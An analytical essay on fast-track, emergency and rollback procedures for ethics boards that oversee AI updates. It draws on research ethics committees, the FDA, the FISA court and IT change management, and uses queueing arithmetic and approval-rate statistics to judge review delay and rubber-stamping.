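American rules on research with people have a simplified track much like China's, called expedited review. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation for most government-funded research, the committee's chair or one experienced member can approve a low-risk study if its type is on a government list, or a minor change to an approved study. That reviewer can demand changes, but only the full committee can refuse approval. The committee must keep its other members informed of expedited approvals. Despite its name, expedited review has no deadline under the regulation.

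The FDA's regulations let a doctor use an experimental treatment before the committee has reviewed the case if the patient's life is in danger, no acceptable standard treatment exists and there is no time to get approval. The doctor must report to the committee within five working days, and any later use of the treatment at that hospital needs review. The FDA must also normally authorise an experimental drug for the patient, which it can do by telephone. If the patient cannot consent and nobody can consent on their behalf, a physician who is not involved in the research must confirm the need in writing, beforehand if possible and otherwise within five working days.

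Meta's Oversight Board first used its 30-day expedited review in December 2023, for two posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. It announced the cases on 7 December and published its decisions twelve days later. Although this was quick for the board, it was slow for posts about a war, and by then Meta had restored both posts with warning screens.

IT departments face urgent changes most often. ITIL 4 (2019), a widely used handbook of IT service management, distinguishes three categories of change. Standard changes are routine and low-risk and follow a pre-approved procedure, so staff can make them without asking again. Normal changes need assessment and approval, from more senior people when the risk is greater. Emergency changes, such as a security patch during an attack, go through a faster process, sometimes run by a small group of senior managers. Staff should still test them as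 far as time allows, but can finish some of the paperwork afterwards.

| Track | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, ordinary | Ethical risk above the everyday level | At least five members, by two-thirds | 30 days, extendable | At least every 12 months |
| China, simplified | Everyday risk or a minor modification | At least two members, who cannot refuse | No separate limit | The committee sets the frequency |
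| China, expert re-examination | One of three listed kinds of system | At least five outside experts, then the committee | 30 days for the experts | At least every 6 months |
| China, emergency | Circumstances such as public emergencies | The committee, with specialists | Generally 72 hours, or 36 before re-examination | Closer than usual |
| US expedited research review | Listed low-risk research or a minor change | The chair or one experienced member, who cannot refuse | None | Other members learn of the approval |
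| US emergency use of a treatment | Danger to life, no alternative, no time | The doctor, usually with FDA authorisation | None before use | Report within 5 working days |
| Oversight Board, expedited | Urgent consequences in the real world | A panel, without the full board | 30 days | Meta must carry out the ruling |
| IT, standard change | Routine, low-risk work | Nobody: the approval already exists | None | Records and occasional checks |
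| IT, normal change | Any other planned change | A manager or group suited to the risk | Set by each organisation | Review after the change |
| IT, emergency change | An incident or an urgent security fix | Often a few senior managers | As soon as possible | Remaining paperwork and review |

### Four ways to save time

These tracks save time by using fewer reviewers, setting a deadline, approving changes in advance or reviewing them afterwards.

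A board with fewer reviewers is more likely to overlook a problem. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw, independently of the others. Five members would have an 83% chance of catching it (1 − 0.7^5), two members 51%, and one member 30%. The true gap is probably smaller, because real members influence one another and each member of a large group may assume that someone else has checked the details. Two well-chosen specialists may also do better than five generalists. But a small panel is weakest when a change causes an unfamiliar kind of harm, because nobody knew which specialist to choose.

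A deadline saves the most time when applications have been sitting unread. If members are already working as fast as they can, they can meet a shorter deadline only by reading less or finding a reason to extend the review. China's committees can extend their 30-day limit when they need more material, and a busy committee can nearly always find more to request. A board should therefore include extensions in the approval times it publishes.

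Approving emergency actions in advance lets a board review them without time pressure. American rules allow something similar for research on emergency medicine. A patient in cardiac arrest can't consent to a trial, so the committee reviews the study months earlier, after the researchers have consulted the community where it will take place. When a patient arrives, the doctors can enrol them within minutes. However, the board has to judge a situation it can only imagine, and if the real emergency is different, the staff may have approval for the wrong action.

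Reviewing a feature after release removes the wait, but the board can then only limit the damage. This is tolerable when the harm shows up quickly and someone can undo it, as with a misplaced button. It is a poor choice for advice that thousands of patients may follow before anyone complains. Reviewers also find it harder to object to a feature that people already use, and if nothing has gone wrong in the first week, they may accept a risk that they would have refused to allow before release.

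### Silence at the deadline

China's Measures have no rule for when a committee misses its deadline. A company can face penalties for starting without approval, so an applicant who hears nothing presumably has to keep waiting.

In the United States, a company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the FDA objects, although an ethics committee must still approve the trial. This rule relies on full-time staff to review every application within the month. If a part-time ethics board adopted it, releases submitted while members were on holiday would go through unreviewed, and teams could time awkward releases accordingly.

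If a board's silence counts as refusal, the board can block a proposal by neglecting it and never has to give a reason. This could happen even to a repair for a dangerous fault.

Under a better rule, the system stays as it is and the decision goes to a named deputy, who has perhaps one more day. The board records the missed deadline so that it can't hide a backlog. The same rule applies when a three-to-two vote falls short of a two-thirds majority.

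Repairs need an exception, because leaving the system as it is may be the most dangerous choice. Suppose a faulty chatbot harms ten patients a week, and there is a 10% chance that the proposed repair would harm 20 a week instead of none. Making the repair would harm an expected two patients a week, while waiting would harm ten. In such a case, the board's silence could count as temporary permission. Delaying a new feature that nobody urgently needs does little harm, so silence should never count as permission to release one.

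### Who may declare an emergency, and when the approval ends

Under China's AI Measures, the committee or service centre chooses the review track. In American emergency treatment, the doctor decides, because nobody else is there in time. The regulation limits this power with conditions that another doctor can check later. The committee can also check them, because it must receive a report within five working days.

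A software team that has promised a launch date can convince itself that a change is an emergency as easily as it can convince itself that a change is minor. Anybody in the company should be able to request an emergency review, including a complaints clerk who notices a pattern, but a duty reviewer outside the team should decide whether to grant it. The reviewer can ask whether people are likely to suffer harm before an ordinary decision arrives, and whether the change would reduce that harm. Correcting a live chatbot that gives a wrong dose would qualify, but responding to a competitor's new product would not. The board should also count urgent requests, because too many of them would slow emergency review.

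An emergency approval should expire, because the board gave it on limited evidence and the reason for hurrying soon passes. The American rule on emergency treatment has this effect because it exempts one use from review and requires review for the next. China's Measures call for closer follow-up of emergency cases but set no expiry date for their approvals.

An emergency approval has to last long enough for an ordinary review. If a team must file the full application within five working days, or about a week, and the board then has 30 days to decide, the approval should last at least 37 days. A limit of 45 days would leave eight to spare. The board also has to state in advance what happens on day 46 if it has not decided. If expiry automatically restored the faulty version, it would bring back the danger that the emergency change removed. For a repair, the board could instead require the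 team to switch off the affected feature until it decides.

### Switching off and rolling back

Most approval rules make it easier to stop something than to start it. Researchers in the United States normally need their committee's approval before they change a study, except when a change is necessary "to eliminate apparent immediate hazards" to participants. For example, they can stop giving a drug that seems to be causing seizures and tell the committee afterwards.

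An AI developer could have a similar power to switch off a feature. Waiting for the board to deliberate would leave people exposed to a known danger, and the developer can usually switch the feature back on if the alarm was false. The developer also has less temptation to abuse this power, since a company seldom gains by withdrawing something its customers use.

The rule gets harder to apply when people depend on the feature. In February 2023 Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, removed the app's erotic role-play feature. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that many users felt their companion had become somebody else, and that these users were more likely to mourn it. Luka later restored the feature for existing users. The removal may still have been right, but it harmed users, and a board might have suggested giving them notice.

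Restoring an earlier version is riskier than switching off one feature, because it changes everything at once. Suppose the hospital with the booking chatbot replaces the underlying model after its board approves the change. Three weeks later, on a Friday evening, a nurse finds that the chatbot is telling some patients to stop their blood thinners too long before an operation. This can cause a stroke, so the hospital cannot wait until Monday.

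The team could restore last month's version, but that version sometimes failed to pass on patients who mentioned chest pain, which was one reason for replacing it. It also can't read appointments that patients have made since the change, and would tell them they have none. The team could instead rewrite the prompt, but the chatbot would then give medical advice under untested instructions. The safest choice is probably to block all answers about medicines and give the ward's telephone number, provided somebody answers it at the weekend.

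Switching off a feature can also make a system less safe, as when the feature is a safety filter. The exemption should therefore cover only changes that remove something the system can do or say and leave every safeguard in place. The developer should tell users where else to get help and report the change to the board within a day.

A full rollback can qualify for the same treatment if the team has prepared it. When the team asks the board to approve a new version, it can test the old one with current data, list the faults that would return and ask for approval of the rollback at the same time. It has to update the list after every release, because a rollback would also undo the repairs in that release.

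## Two simple models: waiting time, and what an approval rate proves

If a board keeps to its limit of 30 days or 72 hours, applicants know the latest they will get a decision. The usual wait depends on how many applications arrive, how long each review takes and which ones go first. Simple queue arithmetic estimates that wait and helps to decide when it is worth accepting. A similar calculation shows why nobody can judge a board's reviews by its approval rate. The numbers in both models are invented for illustration, but figures with a named source are real.

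### How long a change waits

Suppose a board reviews one change at a time, in order of arrival, and can finish an average of ten a week if it always has work. Applications arrive at random moments. Many reviews are short, and a few are very long. Call the average number of arrivals a week λ (lambda) and the board's weekly capacity μ (mu). The board is busy for a share ρ (rho) = λ/μ of the time.

A new application first has to wait for any review already in progress. Long reviews take up more of the board's time than short ones, so an application that arrives during a review has probably arrived during a long one. In this model, the time left in that review averages 1/μ, the same as the average length of a full review. Since the board is busy a fraction ρ of the time, this part of the wait averages ρ/μ.

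The application then waits for everything ahead of it in the line. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number of applications waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. Reviewing them takes ρ times the average wait. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), a textbook, uses the same steps for more complicated queues. Here they give:

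wait = ρ/μ + ρ × wait, and therefore wait = ρ/(μ − λ)

Adding the review itself gives the approval latency.

| Applications a week | Share of time the board is busy | Average wait before review | Average approval latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 2.8 days | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 13.3 days | 14.0 days |

Between the top and bottom rows, applications rise by 19% and the wait almost quintuples. A board that is busy 95% of the time has few quiet hours to catch up after a difficult case. Managers who keep every member fully occupied therefore create a long queue, perhaps without knowing it.

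In this model, about 14% of applications take more than twice the average latency, which means over two weeks when nine arrive each week. If every review took the same time, the average wait would halve. Real applications may well arrive less evenly than the model assumes, because several teams are likely to submit changes just before a product launch, and that would make the wait longer.

The formula applies only while the board can keep up. Suppose 11 applications arrive each week and the board caps its reviews at ten. The backlog grows by one a week, so after a year about 52 applications are waiting and a new one will wait more than five weeks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output, recommends a cap of this kind because it keeps reviewers from skimming. It also proves that the cap cannot by itself limit the backlog. That requires more reviewers or fewer cases that need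 review.

The easier way for a board to shorten the wait is to read less. If it receives 9.5 applications a week and spends one-sixth less time on each review, its capacity rises from 10 to 12 a week and the average wait falls from 13.3 days to 2.2. An outsider who sees only the shorter wait cannot tell whether the members cut out wasted effort or stopped reading the test results.

A board might instead ask an AI system to draft its reviews. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), which models this kind of work, AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking the drafts and repairing missed errors takes less human time than the old method. Suppose a manual review takes four hours and checking a draft takes one. If checking misses an error in one draft in ten, and each missed error later takes 30 hours to repair, the average is again four hours per review and the board saves no time. These rare,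 long repairs also make the workload less even, which lengthens the queue even if the average workload falls.

### What an urgent lane does to everyone else

An urgent lane lets some applications go ahead of others, but they still have to wait for any review in progress to finish. Cobham's *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954) worked out the average waits, using urgent messages on a crowded communication channel as an example. If urgent cases take up a share u of the board's time, they wait (ρ/μ)/(1 − u) on average, and ordinary cases wait 1/(1 − ρ) times as long.

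At nine applications a week, the results are as follows.

| Share of applications marked urgent | Urgent cases wait | Other cases wait | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.3 days | 6.3 days |
| 10% | 0.7 days | 6.9 days | 6.3 days |
| 60% | 1.4 days | 13.7 days | 6.3 days |
| 90% | 3.3 days | 33.2 days | 6.3 days |

The average wait stays the same, so the urgent lane only moves delay from some applicants to others. With 10% of cases marked urgent, this works well, because urgent cases save more than five days and the others lose about half a day. With 60%, the wait for ordinary cases doubles. A team that has just waited two weeks for a minor change has a good reason to call the next one urgent, and each team that does so lengthens the ordinary wait for the rest.

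An urgent lane leaves the average wait unchanged only if urgent and ordinary cases take equally long to review. In an exercise adapted from the queueing textbook, a board receives two kinds of change, each arriving once every two days on average. Reviews average half a day for one kind and a full day for the other. If review times vary as before, the average wait is 2.5 days when cases are reviewed in order of arrival, 2.1 days when the quick reviews go first and 3.1 days when the slow ones do. An urgent lane full of complicated cases therefore adds to the total delay. It may still be justified, since a complicated case can also be the one that is hurting people.

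A priority lane can be crowded even when teams are not abusing it. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* examines how to divide cases between lanes when delay does more harm to some than to others. With two lanes and a heavy load, it can be best to give priority to "practically all" cases. The few left behind wait a very long time, which is acceptable if the delay does little harm, as with a new colour scheme. But the result assumes that one person assigns the priorities and knows how much harm each delay would do, whereas teams that assign their own priority know mainly how delay affects them.

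An urgent lane can also hide an overload. Cobham (1955), in *Priority Assignment*, withdrew his earlier claim that the formula for a single queue still held when cases keep arriving faster than anyone can handle them. With 11 applications a week, 10% of them urgent, the urgent cases would still wait only about 0.8 days, while the ordinary backlog would grow by one every week. A company that published only its urgent response times would appear to be keeping up.

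### Waiting for the next meeting

In the model so far, the board announces each decision as soon as it finishes the review, but many boards decide only at meetings. If members prepare cases between meetings, a case that is ready waits half the interval on average, which is 3.5 days for weekly meetings and about 15 for monthly ones. At nine applications a week, monthly meetings raise the average latency from seven days to 22.

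Irregular meetings lengthen the average wait. If the gaps alternate between 15 and 45 days, there is still a meeting every 30 days on average, but the mean wait rises to almost 19 days because more cases fall into the long gaps. A rule that papers must arrive a week before the meeting adds seven days.

An urgent lane helps little under these conditions. With 10% of cases marked urgent, an urgent application would get a decision after about 16 days instead of 22, and 15 of those 16 days would be spent waiting for the board to meet. The board needs somebody who can decide urgent cases without waiting for the next meeting.

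The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on US government requests to monitor foreign powers and their agents, has such an arrangement. One of its 11 judges is on duty each week and handles most of the work alone. The government must normally submit a draft request at least seven days before it wants a ruling, but emergencies are exempt. At least three of the judges must live near Washington so that one is always within reach. An ethics board could copy the duty rota.

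### When review before release is worth the delay

A simple rule compares what a review prevents with what the delay costs. The board should review a change before release if

q × s × L > c × W

where q is the chance that the change is harmful, s is the board's catch rate, L is the loss that reviewing it before release would prevent, c is the cost of one day's delay, and W is the number of days the review takes.

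Suppose 2% of changes are harmful, the board catches 80% of those, and catching one before release saves $500,000. A review is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $8,000, on average. If each day of delay costs $1,000, a review that takes more than eight days costs more than it saves. If the change repairs a feature that many people depend on, and a day of delay costs $20,000, the limit is about ten hours.

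Under the first set of figures, a board that receives nine applications a week is worth consulting because its latency averages seven days. At 9.5 applications a week, the average latency is 14 days, and the company would do better to release the change without waiting, even though the board's members are just as skilled. If the board meets only once a month, the wait for a meeting is enough to exceed the limit.

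The rule can even favour a less thorough board. Suppose the board that receives 9.5 applications a week raises its weekly capacity to 12 by reading less, and its catch rate falls by half, to 40%. Each review is then worth $4,000, takes 2.8 days and costs $2,800. The more careful reviews were worth $8,000 but cost $14,000. Quick reviews therefore don't prove rubber-stamping. They may be the right choice when delay is expensive, provided the board knows how much its catch rate has fallen.

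L depends on what happens if the board does not review a change before release. The board could review it afterwards, at the same speed and with the same catch rate. If a harmful change does h dollars of damage a day until that review ends, catching it before release saves h × W, so W cancels out of the rule. The board should then review first if q × s × h is greater than c. With the figures above, a harmful change would have to do more than $62,500 of damage a day to justify a delay that costs $1,000 a day, however long the review takes.

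This shortcut works only for damage that stops when the developer reverses the change. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI systems that act on their own, requires a time limit on any wait for a human decision, based on how long the action stays reversible. If the damage became permanent after ten days, about 24% of reviews in the queue with an average latency of seven days would finish too late.

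It is easy to exaggerate c. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, examines a calculation by Whitney and Schneider about ISIS-2, a large trial of drugs for heart attacks. They multiplied 19,633 patients a month by a 5.6% reduction in deaths, eight months of delay and a 75% rate of uptake, and arrived at 6,538 lives lost to research regulation. (The rounded figures give slightly more.)

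Hunter objects that much of the delay came from asking patients for informed consent, which the researchers should have done whether or not a rule required it. The calculation is also based on a treatment that worked, whereas delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. And researchers do other work while they wait for approval, so the total amount of research hardly falls.

The objections about consent and hindsight apply well to AI updates. In estimating c, a company should leave out the time its team needs for proper testing anyway, and average over updates that turn out to be worthless. If one update in ten is worth $10,000 a day and the others nothing, then c is $1,000 for an update whose value nobody knows yet. The point about other work is weaker here, because moving engineers to another task does not help a patient who is getting wrong advice from a chatbot today.

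A company should also check whose time W includes. Hunter reports that applications to research ethics committees in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in review, including 32 days with the researchers, who were presumably answering comments. Some of that work may have improved the studies.

The rule leaves out several things a board should care about. It treats a 2% chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 billion, because the expected loss is $10,000 in both cases. A company can recover from the smaller loss but perhaps not the larger, and no later profit makes up for a death. For irreversible harms, a board may reasonably insist on reviewing the change first, whatever the delay costs.

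The formula also adds the cost of delay and the harm as if they fell on one person, although the company usually bears much of the cost and users bear much of the harm. The company tends to supply the estimates, so it has a reason to pick a high c and a low L.

False refusals also cost money. If the board wrongly refuses 1% of harmless changes, and each of these refusals loses a benefit worth $200,000, the average cost is almost $2,000 per application. This lowers the limit in the example from eight days to about six.

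### What an approval rate proves

The delay rule depends on the catch rate, which companies seldom know. They do know how many applications the board approved, and critics often treat a high approval rate as proof of rubber-stamping.

Suppose a developer submits 1,000 changes, of which 20 are harmful. A careful board refuses 80% of the harmful changes and 1% of the harmless ones. That is 16 harmful changes and about ten harmless ones, so it approves 97.4% of the total. Another board refuses the same number of changes at random. It also approves 97.4%, but on average it refuses only about 0.5 harmful changes.

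| Board | Harmful changes stopped | Harmless changes refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 of 20 | 9.8 of 980 | 97.4% |
| Draws lots | 0.5 of 20 | 25.3 of 980 | 97.4% |
| Signs everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 100% |
| Careful, with a safer developer | 1.6 of 2 | 10 of 998 | 98.8% |

The last row has the same careful board, but the approval rate goes up because the developer's own testers have removed most of the harmful changes before they reach it. The rate depends at least as much on the applicants as on the reviewers. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were harmful, the same board would approve only 83%.

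The surveillance court's approval rate, for example, depends on whether officials count final applications or earlier drafts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified the orders in eight. The court system's administrative office counts the drafts that the government submits beforehand, including those for physical searches. Of 257 drafts in the same year, the court granted 157 (61%) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

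The gap arises because the government learns of the judge's objections before filing the final version, and can then rewrite or withdraw the request. Even the count of drafts understates the judges' influence because, as the court notes, it leaves out cases in which a judge granted the original request only after the government supplied important extra facts.

Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* covers an earlier period, 1979 to 2012, when the court denied 11 of 33,900 requests. Clarke argues that we should expect this approval rate of 99.97% if applying takes time and puts the applicants' reputation at risk, and if they can predict the court's answer. Government lawyers have filed thousands of requests, so they know which ones would fail and don't file them. Judges approved 99.93% of about 50,000 wiretap applications in criminal cases, where the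 court also hears only the government's side.

Clarke concedes that the comparison with wiretaps is not decisive, because the judges who approve wiretaps may be rubber-stamping too. A strict, predictable court and a court that approves anything would both have approval rates close to 100%. Clarke concludes that critics should examine what the court approves instead of how often it approves. The same advice applies to an ethics board, because it normally hears only from the team that wants the release.

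Withdrawals and corrections can easily erase a board's successes from its record. Suppose the careful board's secretary warns teams informally, and they withdraw or repair all 16 harmful changes that the board would have stopped. The only refusals left on record are the ten or so harmless changes that the board refused by mistake, and the approval rate rises to 99%.

Deterrence is even harder to detect. If teams never propose 15 of the 20 harmful changes because they expect a refusal, the board receives the other five and stops four. It has prevented 19 harmful changes, but only four of them appear in its records. The board cannot simply take credit for the other 15, because a company whose teams were careful all along would have identical records. Fear of refusal may also discourage useful changes, which would also be missing from the records. The approval rates of real software change boards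 should be interpreted with the same caution.

### Better measures of rubber-stamping

Five other measures are more informative, although a company can misread or manipulate each of them.

- Substantive changes required. The board counts the conditions that alter what a system may do or whom it may serve, and ignores corrections of wording. Teams can inflate the count by asking for something they expect to give up.
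- Overrides. If the board never departs from the recommendations its staff prepare, the staff are probably making the decisions. If managers often release a change over the board's objection, the board may be scrutinising changes carefully and still have little effect.
- Duplicate reviews. Two panels examine the same sample of applications without seeing each other's decisions.
- Incidents among approved changes. The company traces each harmful event to a change and checks whether the board had approved it.
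- Planted cases. Someone inserts applications with known faults and counts how many the board stops.

Duplicate reviews are easy to misinterpret because most proposed changes are harmless. Two panels that each approve 97.4% of changes by drawing lots would agree on about 95% of cases, while two careful panels would agree on about 97%. Their shared refusals differ more clearly, because out of 1,000 changes the careful panels would both refuse about 13, and the panels drawing lots would both refuse fewer than one on average. Comparing refusals still fails if the panels share a blind spot, so they should not have the same training or manager.

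Incidents take time to accumulate. In the example, the careful board lets through four harmful changes and the board that draws lots lets through more than 19. But after its first 100 approvals, the board that draws lots would still have a 13% chance of a clean record. A clean record also means little if nobody looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a company that reports no incidents.

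Changes in reviewers' habits can give an earlier warning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, and whether they spend no longer on complex cases than on simple ones. Both checks are useful only if the time measured is time spent reading.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI systems. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The code was probably waiting in a longer queue, but a company that measured only the hours might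 have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more careful.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many uneventful reviews. But the AI systems also received updates during the study, so their code may have deserved more approvals and fewer comments. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months. This is evidence against a general loss of standards, but it is also consistent with the AI code having improved. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot show whether reviewers had good reason to trust the AI code or were not paying close attention.

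Other evidence makes inattention plausible. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they sometimes gave up reviewing what an AI assistant was doing because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. The study warns that repeated approval may come from habit or a need to keep moving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see a recommendation, and that they give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Somebody should then audit a sample of the approvals. Written reasons help the auditor only if they refer to the particular case, because a tired reviewer can paste the same sentence into every form.

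Planted cases measure the catch rate directly, since whoever plants them knows the right answer. Suppose a board misses all ten planted faults. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital's 2,000 error-free tests, a board that catches 26% of faults like these would miss all ten about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)^10 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the board catches fewer than 26% of such faults. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 37%.

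Surgeons use similar arithmetic for complications that have not happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule of three, a shortcut that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. For ten planted cases this gives 30%, which is too high because the shortcut is meant for samples of more than 30.

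The 26% is the upper limit of plausible catch rates and a poor estimate of the actual one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such limits can mislead people who use them in later calculations, and advise using everything already known about the likely rate. If every catch rate seemed equally likely before the test, the best estimate after ten misses is one in 12, or about 8%. Under the delay rule, at $1,000 a day, a 26% catch rate would justify a review of 2.6 days, while 8% would justify less than one day.

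Ten cases are also too few to show that a board is good. If it catches eight of them, its true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The result applies only to the kind of fault the tester thought of planting, and a board that easily spots a missing privacy notice may still overlook a chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it. Members who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the planted applications should arrive unannounced, over several months, and in the same format as the real ones. Someone outside the board has to keep a list of the planted applications so that no planted change reaches the live system.

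## Records of research ethics committees: speed, changes requested and disagreement

Research ethics committees record when each application arrives and what they decide, so researchers can compare decades of real files with the simple models. The files contain good data on speed, some on the changes committees request, and very little on whether the reviews made anyone safer.

### Where the time goes

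Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, analysed 807 clinical trials that committees at five University of California campuses approved in 2014. Approval took longer where each member of staff handled more applications, as the queue model would predict. It was faster where more of the staff held a professional certificate. It may also have been faster where committees met more often, but the evidence for this was weaker. These are correlations, so a campus can't use them to work out how many days it would save by hiring another person.

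Among phase 3 trials, the large late-stage tests of a treatment, three of the 15 committees accounted for 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews, although they handled only 30% of the trials. Their median review took 57 days, against 28.5 for the other twelve, a difference that a university-wide average would hide. Caligiuri and colleagues suggest that these three committees may have had more work or less knowledge of the field, or that their members may have competed to find errors.

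Much of the delay came from other reviews, such as those of biological safety and of which treatments the patient's insurance would cover. On two campuses, half of the trials needed at least three of these reviews, and the median approval time was 85 days. On the other three campuses, only 15% of trials needed that many, and the median was 58 days. Caligiuri and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 218 cancer trials, in which ethics approval took less than a quarter of the time needed to start a trial. An AI developer with a late release would need to check how long its legal and security reviews took before attributing the delay to its ethics board.

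During the study, the directors of the ethics offices received monthly reports on the quality of their data. The median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, which Caligiuri and colleagues attribute to frequent feedback. But the study included only trials that were both submitted and approved in 2014, so a trial submitted in January could take almost a year and still count, while one submitted in September needed approval within four months. If the quarters refer to submission dates, this rule explains part of the improvement.

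Delay can also build up before a committee receives an application. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports on one low-risk study in which nurses at 14 American hospitals noted everyday failures in how their wards worked. Twelve committees used expedited review and two held a full meeting. On average, they approved the study in 14 working days. The local researchers had taken 45 working days to submit it, even though the coordinating centre had sent them a completed application to copy, and the hospitals took another 30 to start after approval. Committee review therefore took up about a sixth of the total time.

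The average time to submission was 33 days after excluding two hospitals that were busy with other priorities, such as an accreditation visit. Patel and colleagues think unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the rules may explain some of the remaining time. Approval latency starts with a complete application and excludes the time before submission, so a board can report quick decisions even if its forms take weeks to fill in.

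### Fast-track review during COVID-19

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, ethics committees in many countries gave priority to research on the virus. England's Health Research Authority received more than 300 applications, according to its report *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly*. It reviewed the most urgent tenth in less than 24 hours, a further 60% in less than 72 hours and the rest within a week. Full approval took seven days on average, which the Authority called a 90% reduction. That implies a usual time of about 70 days.

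Better data come from *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021), which compared 28 COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary ones from the same months of 2019. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) collected figures on 822 studies at 11 institutions. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* followed a single committee through the pandemic.

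| Where | Kind of review | Usual time | Time in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | COVID-19 research | About 70 days | 7 days |
| Netherlands | COVID-19 research | 98 days | 10.5 days |
| United States | COVID-19 research, full committee | 40 days | 16 days |
| United States | COVID-19 research, expedited | 20 days | 15 days |
| Kyrgyz committee | Expedited | 15.5 working days | 9.5 working days |
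| Kyrgyz committee | Regular | 9.5 working days | 11 working days |

The Dutch and Kyrgyz figures are medians and the others are averages. The usual American times come from an earlier survey of other institutions, so the comparison with them is rough.

Expedited review saved almost no time in the American sample, although one experienced member can do it alone. At the Kyrgyz committee, it was slower than regular review until the pandemic. A board that opens a simplified track should therefore measure whether it is faster than regular review.

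The Dutch committees saved time in several ways, few of which required anyone to read less carefully. Seven of the 16 committees with a fast track set up a special subcommittee. Members were at home and could meet online, even at weekends. Committees began work on incomplete files, and the regulator stopped insisting on ink signatures. The time taken by the committees themselves fell from 50 days to eight, and researchers must have answered comments much faster too.

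But five of the 21 Dutch committee representatives thought the fast track had delayed other reviews, and in interviews some said that amendments to approved studies had been delayed most. This matters for a board that oversees AI updates, because most of its work would be reviewing amendments. The delays were limited because hospitals had put much of their ordinary research on hold. An AI company in an emergency would probably continue its other releases, so the delays would be worse.

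Even committees that specialise in emergencies were sometimes slow. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies* reports that the World Health Organization's committee took six working days on average to review Ebola studies. The committee of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières took more than 30 days from first request to final approval. In Kenya, reviews were faster during the COVID-19 pandemic than before it, but committees generally missed their own targets.

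The quality of fast reviews is harder to judge. In the Dutch survey, 90% of committee representatives said that the quality had been the same as usual, but only 62% said that the review had been as strict. Both answers can be true if committees dropped only trivial objections, and one representative described being less fussy about details. The representatives were rating their own work, but their ratings get some support from a researcher who received 33 questions on a fast-track application, most of them sensible.

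The Dutch committees rejected two of the 28 COVID-19 studies and none of the 443 ordinary ones. If rejections were random, the chance of both falling on COVID-19 studies would be about 0.3%. The committees were evidently not approving COVID-19 studies automatically. But a third of the representatives thought the COVID-19 applications were worse than usual, and two rejections are too few to show whether the committees caught most of the bad ones.

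Taylor and colleagues examined documents that six institutions supplied on 194 COVID-19 studies. For 150 of these studies, the documents were plain approval letters with standard wording. The files on the other 44 contained comments, mostly about missing attachments and similar defects. In 15 cases, or 8% of the total, a committee raised a general ethical concern, such as risk or privacy. Even where the file held only a plain letter, members may have settled questions by telephone or in letters that the institutions did not share. Without files from before the pandemic, it is also impossible to say whether 8% is low.

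During fast review, Dutch committees often did not know which other studies were recruiting the same patients, a problem that more care on each application would not have fixed. Some committees worried about how much blood researchers were taking from each person, and several drug trials could not find enough participants once the first wave had passed. An AI board could make the same mistake if one panel approved a chatbot's access to patients' records and another approved its ability to send messages. Each change might be safe alone, but together they would let the chatbot send private information to the wrong person.

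The Health Research Authority, England's regulator, later extended fast-track review to some trials unrelated to COVID-19. According to the authority, this cut review time from 28 days to 14. In its *Ethics Review Programme update* (2021), it told its board that the quality of review was "being maintained". This was the regulator's judgement of its own pilot, which was still running.

### What committees ask applicants to change

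Approval letters give a committee's decision but seldom record what its members discussed. Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 committee meetings at ten leading American medical centres between 2006 and 2009 for their paper *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012). For each of the 104 applications reviewed, they noted which federal approval criteria the application did not adequately address and whether the committee raised those criteria.

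Committees discussed informed consent in 98% of the reviews and questioned it or asked for changes in 88%. They were much less reliable on the other criteria.

| Criterion | Applications that did not deal with it adequately | Committee did not discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
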